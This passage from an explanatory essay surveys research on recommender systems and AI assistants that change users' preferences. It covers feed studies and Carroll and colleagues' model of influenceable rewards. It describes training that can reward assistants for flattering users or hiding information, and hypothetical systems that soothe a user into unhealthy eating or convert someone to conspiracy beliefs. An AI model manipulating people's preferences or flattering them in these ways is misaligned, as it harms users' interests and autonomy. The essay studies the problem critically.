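| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but had a higher opinion of them. The reported t-statistics imply that enjoyment was lower by roughly 0.26 standard deviations, while feeling better off was higher by 0.37 and willingness to use the service again by only 0.09. A company might reasonably doubt that the small increase in willingness to return would make up for losing almost a quarter of its clicks.

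The "ideal" algorithm's task was also fairly easy. When the two algorithms chose different articles in the training data, the "ideal" algorithm's choice scored about 15 points higher out of 100 on how much people ideally wanted to read it, and only about 4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. Most participants were therefore not giving up something they badly wanted, as a smoker does when quitting. They also read only one short article and reported how they felt straight afterwards, so their answers don't show whether someone who felt better off after reading about pensions later opened one.

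Khambatta and colleagues define an ideal preference as one that a person wants to have, which makes it a second-order preference. Their question comes close to measuring this, but people could interpret it differently. A woman who gives the pensions article 20 for "actually" and 80 for "ideally" may wish that pensions interested her more. Or she may mean that she would read it if she had a free afternoon, or that sensible people read such articles. Her answers don't show that she wants to stop enjoying scandal.

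### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the feed of Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

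Participants liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its choices of political tweets less (by 0.18). The political tweets it chose expressed much more anger (by 0.75) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the company could easily have taken the algorithm for an improvement.

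The researchers then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty in all, by what the person had said about them. The new top ten tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer were hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People asked what they want to see may therefore choose a feed that is more comfortable but no fairer. This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the re-ranked feed, so the study doesn't show how people would behave if they used such a feed every day.

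The question Milli and colleagues asked measures a stated first-order preference, because it is about what appears in a feed. Some people who answered "no" may have found a tweet dull, while others may have known that they would read every reply to it and hated the thought. Only the second group would have reason to want a different preference, and the survey does not distinguish between the two groups.

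*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their values. In late 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and asked the users how important they found 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model identified which values each post expressed. The researchers then measured how closely each user's ranking of the values matched other rankings, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

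Users' values correlated moderately with the posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average) but negatively with what the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies partly explain the negative correlation. People mostly like and repost things that express their own values, but they also reply to things that offend them, and X's algorithm may give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. However, the evidence about people's own behaviour is thin. It includes 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 participants, and fewer than 7 per cent were replies.

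A mismatch of this kind doesn't show that anyone wants different preferences. A man who values kindness may spend his evenings arguing with cruel strangers and be proud of it. He would endorse the behaviour that fills his feed with cruelty, though perhaps not the feed itself.

### Asking while people scroll

Platforms already offer buttons such as "not interested", but few people use them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that prompts people to think about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. A user can enter a subject and choose "See More" or "Avoid". The extension also suggests entries. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to add video games to the "Avoid" list. It asks about clips it cannot classify, and periodically summarises what the user has been watching.

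Compass follows these instructions by adding and removing videos directly. It also imitates a viewer who has the listed preferences, so that YouTube's algorithm learns from behaviour that is not the user's own. A user who cannot resist gaming clips can therefore have the software act for her as a viewer who resists them.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people. Some used the full system, while the others had to remember to state their preferences and update their feeds themselves. With the full system, videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of their feeds and 58.7 per cent of their viewing time, compared with 20.3 and 21.0 per cent for the other group. People using the full system revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. The two groups found their versions about equally easy to use.

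The differences are large, but each group had only seven or eight people, so one or two unusual participants could have affected them a good deal. The experiment still suggests that letting people state their preferences achieves little if they forget to do it. Compass collects "reflective preferences", which people form by considering their goals and values. These need not be second-order. A viewer who finds gaming clips boring and one who finds them irresistible would both choose "Avoid". The second may wish she didn't want to watch them. Compass serves that wish by removing the clips, as locking away the cigarettes does for a smoker, but she may still crave the clips.

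Because the extension suggests preferences, it could also help create them. A viewer who had never minded his gaming clips might start to disapprove of them after the extension suggests three times that he avoid them.

### What assistants should help with

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. One test it gives for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether the user would endorse that reliance "on reflection". Someone who asks for code but doesn't want to learn programming, for instance, may endorse relying on Claude to write it. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, has rules with a similar purpose, which tell the assistant not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of its own agenda.

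Anthropic's standard is close to Railton's, since it concerns what a person would approve of and not only what she approves of now. But the constitution gives no procedure for finding this out, so Claude has to guess from the conversation. It does not specify how much the user should know when she reflects, or what to do if her conclusions would vary from day to day. A more practical check on manipulation is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This would catch an assistant that praised a bad business plan to keep its author coming back, but not one that openly and sincerely encouraged her to rely on it for everything.

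The training method may also work against the standard. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an assistant's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that people give these ratings after reading the responses, which may already have influenced them. Without special precautions, training can therefore reward an assistant for flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

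Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Deciding which request to follow is already hard. But suppose the assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. She now wants the burgers and approves of wanting them, so asking whether she endorses her preferences would reveal no problem.

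### When a system can change both orders of preference

A recommender system could do the same to a woman who scrolls through videos every evening and wishes she preferred reading. Suppose it can leave her preferences alone, help her come to prefer reading, or make her approve of her scrolling. Showing her clips that portray readers as pretentious might achieve the last in only a few months. The table gives the value of an average evening under each policy, measured by her present preferences and by the two sets of preferences she might acquire.

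| What the system does | Her present preferences | Preferences of a contented reader | Preferences of a contented scroller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Helps her prefer reading | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Makes her a contented scroller | 0 | 0 | 4 |

By her present preferences, becoming a contented scroller is even worse than scrolling with regret. But if the system judges each policy by the preferences she will have at the end of it, leaving her alone scores 1, helping her read scores 3 and making her a contented scroller scores 4. Helping her read and making her a contented scroller would both remove the conflict between her first-order and second-order preferences, and she would be grateful for either. The system would choose the second because it would leave her the most pleased.

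Carroll and colleagues developed a formal model for problems like this. The usual mathematical model of an AI agent, a Markov decision process, uses one fixed reward function to score everything that happens. In their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person has a cognitive state θ that includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The state can change, partly because of what the AI does, and each state has its own reward function R_θ. The designers must then decide which of these functions should score each action. If no policy is best by all of them, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

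One natural choice is to score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement do roughly this. In their example, Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him a believer who wants more. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

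They also prove a more general result for cases where a system can irreversibly change a person's preferences. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. It will do so however much reward is lost at first, because the later gains eventually exceed that loss.

Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't always help. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces users' trust in the platform later. A system that considers only the next click will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may not.

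### Initial and final preferences

A system that judged everything by a person's initial preferences would protect the reluctant scroller by helping her prefer reading, as the table shows. It would also respect Alice's first request and never show Bob a conspiracy theory.

But people's initial preferences can be bad. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he began to doubt them, it would try to persuade him again. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot for Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that aimed to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

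A person's initial preferences can favour a change that the person will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. If he became one, he would dislike the life. A system that served his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, although each day as a poet would score −10 by his new preferences.

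Judging a system by people's final preferences allows for learning. Someone who reluctantly takes up the piano may be very glad of it ten years later, and it would be unreasonable to judge the lessons only by what she wanted at the start. However, this standard also gives the system a strong incentive to make people easy to please. Even a system that planned only one step ahead would gain by converting Bob, because the converted Bob would also score the step that converted him.

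Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each fails in some case. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which avoids holding her to her current ones. But if the scroller would have become content anyway, the system would serve that contentment. A stricter rule forbids the system to change how her preferences would naturally develop at all, which also prevents it from helping her. Designers can also pick one set of preferences as correct, as Yudkowsky's proposal does with extrapolated volition, but then they have to justify the choice.

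Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is that a policy should be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Making the woman a contented scroller fails this test because, by her present preferences, it scores 0 and doing nothing scores 1. Helping her to prefer reading also fails because, by a contented scroller's preferences, it scores 1 and doing nothing scores 2. Only leaving her alone passes. She is therefore denied the help she wants because of preferences she has never had, which the system could give her but has not. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may often permit only inaction.

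### Approval of the process

A friend could also lead the reluctant scroller to approve of her evenings, by pointing out that she looks down on videos only because her parents did and that she learns a great deal from the ones she watches. The friend and the platform would leave her with the same preferences, but she may well think that only the platform had wronged her. This suggests judging how her preferences change as well as the preferences themselves.

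The model of Carroll and colleagues cannot easily represent such a judgement. Its reward functions score events and actions, so they would give an evening of scrolling the same score whether or not she regretted it. The table above includes her attitude in what each set of preferences evaluates. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, so that a system could represent her wish not to become a contented scroller. The system could then also represent the contented scroller's approval of how she became one, and the designers would still have to choose between that wish and that approval.

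If they ask her beforehand, she may refuse to hear her friend's argument because she can't yet see its force, but if they wait until afterwards, the platform may have changed her view of its methods as well as her view of videos. The conditions that Dworkin and Christman placed on manipulated desires face similar difficulties. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story, in which the influence seems welcome, can fit the same mathematics as Bob's, with the same scores and changes of preference, so the scores alone cannot show whether an influence is welcome.

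Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose directly governing how AI systems change people's preferences. They regard this influence as unavoidable and divide preferences into several layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Under their proposal, an AI system should try to increase a person's well-being, but only by policies that satisfy five constraints. They call these "meta-preferences", although the designers impose them and the person need not hold them.

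The first constraint is inner coherence, which limits how much a person's layers of preference conflict over time. The reluctant scroller's layers conflict every evening if the system leaves her alone, but making her content to scroll would end the conflict just as effectively as teaching her to love books. The second is reflective endorsement, which limits how much she would regret the whole course of events. Kanwal and Tran measure this regret by her preferences at the end, so making her content to scroll would satisfy this constraint too.

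The third constraint, bounded influence, is more likely to protect her. It compares her preferences on each evening with what they would have been under some baseline, and limits the total difference. Suppose we measure her attitude on a scale from 0 for a contented scroller to 10 for a contented reader, and without the system she would stay at 5. A system that immediately moved her to either end and kept her there for 30 evenings would produce a total difference of 30 × 5 = 150. A limit of 100 would rule out both changes and a limit of 200 would allow both, because the total counts the size of each difference but not its direction. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, which they describe as a cap on the speed of change. But their formula again compares her with the baseline on each evening, so it limits how far she moves, not how fast.

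Under the fourth constraint, epistemic integrity, a system must not increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. It could not tell the scroller that videos improve her eyesight, but it could still show her a careful selection of true and charming clips. Under the last constraint, a system should keep a person's options open when her preferences are uncertain or in conflict. This is a good reason not to push the scroller either way while she is torn. If she nevertheless came to approve wholeheartedly of scrolling, the conflict would be over, and the system would have less reason to be cautious.

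Kanwal and Tran leave the constraints' most important quantities open, including the limits, the measures of conflict and regret, and the baseline. Their paper is a theoretical sketch with no experiment. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be what a human tutor would do. They also concede that comparing a person with how she would be without the system is inadequate if her preferences already involve an addiction, because she may need the system to intervene. Someone would then have to decide whether the woman's scrolling is an addiction or a hobby, and she gives a different answer before and after the system has changed her.
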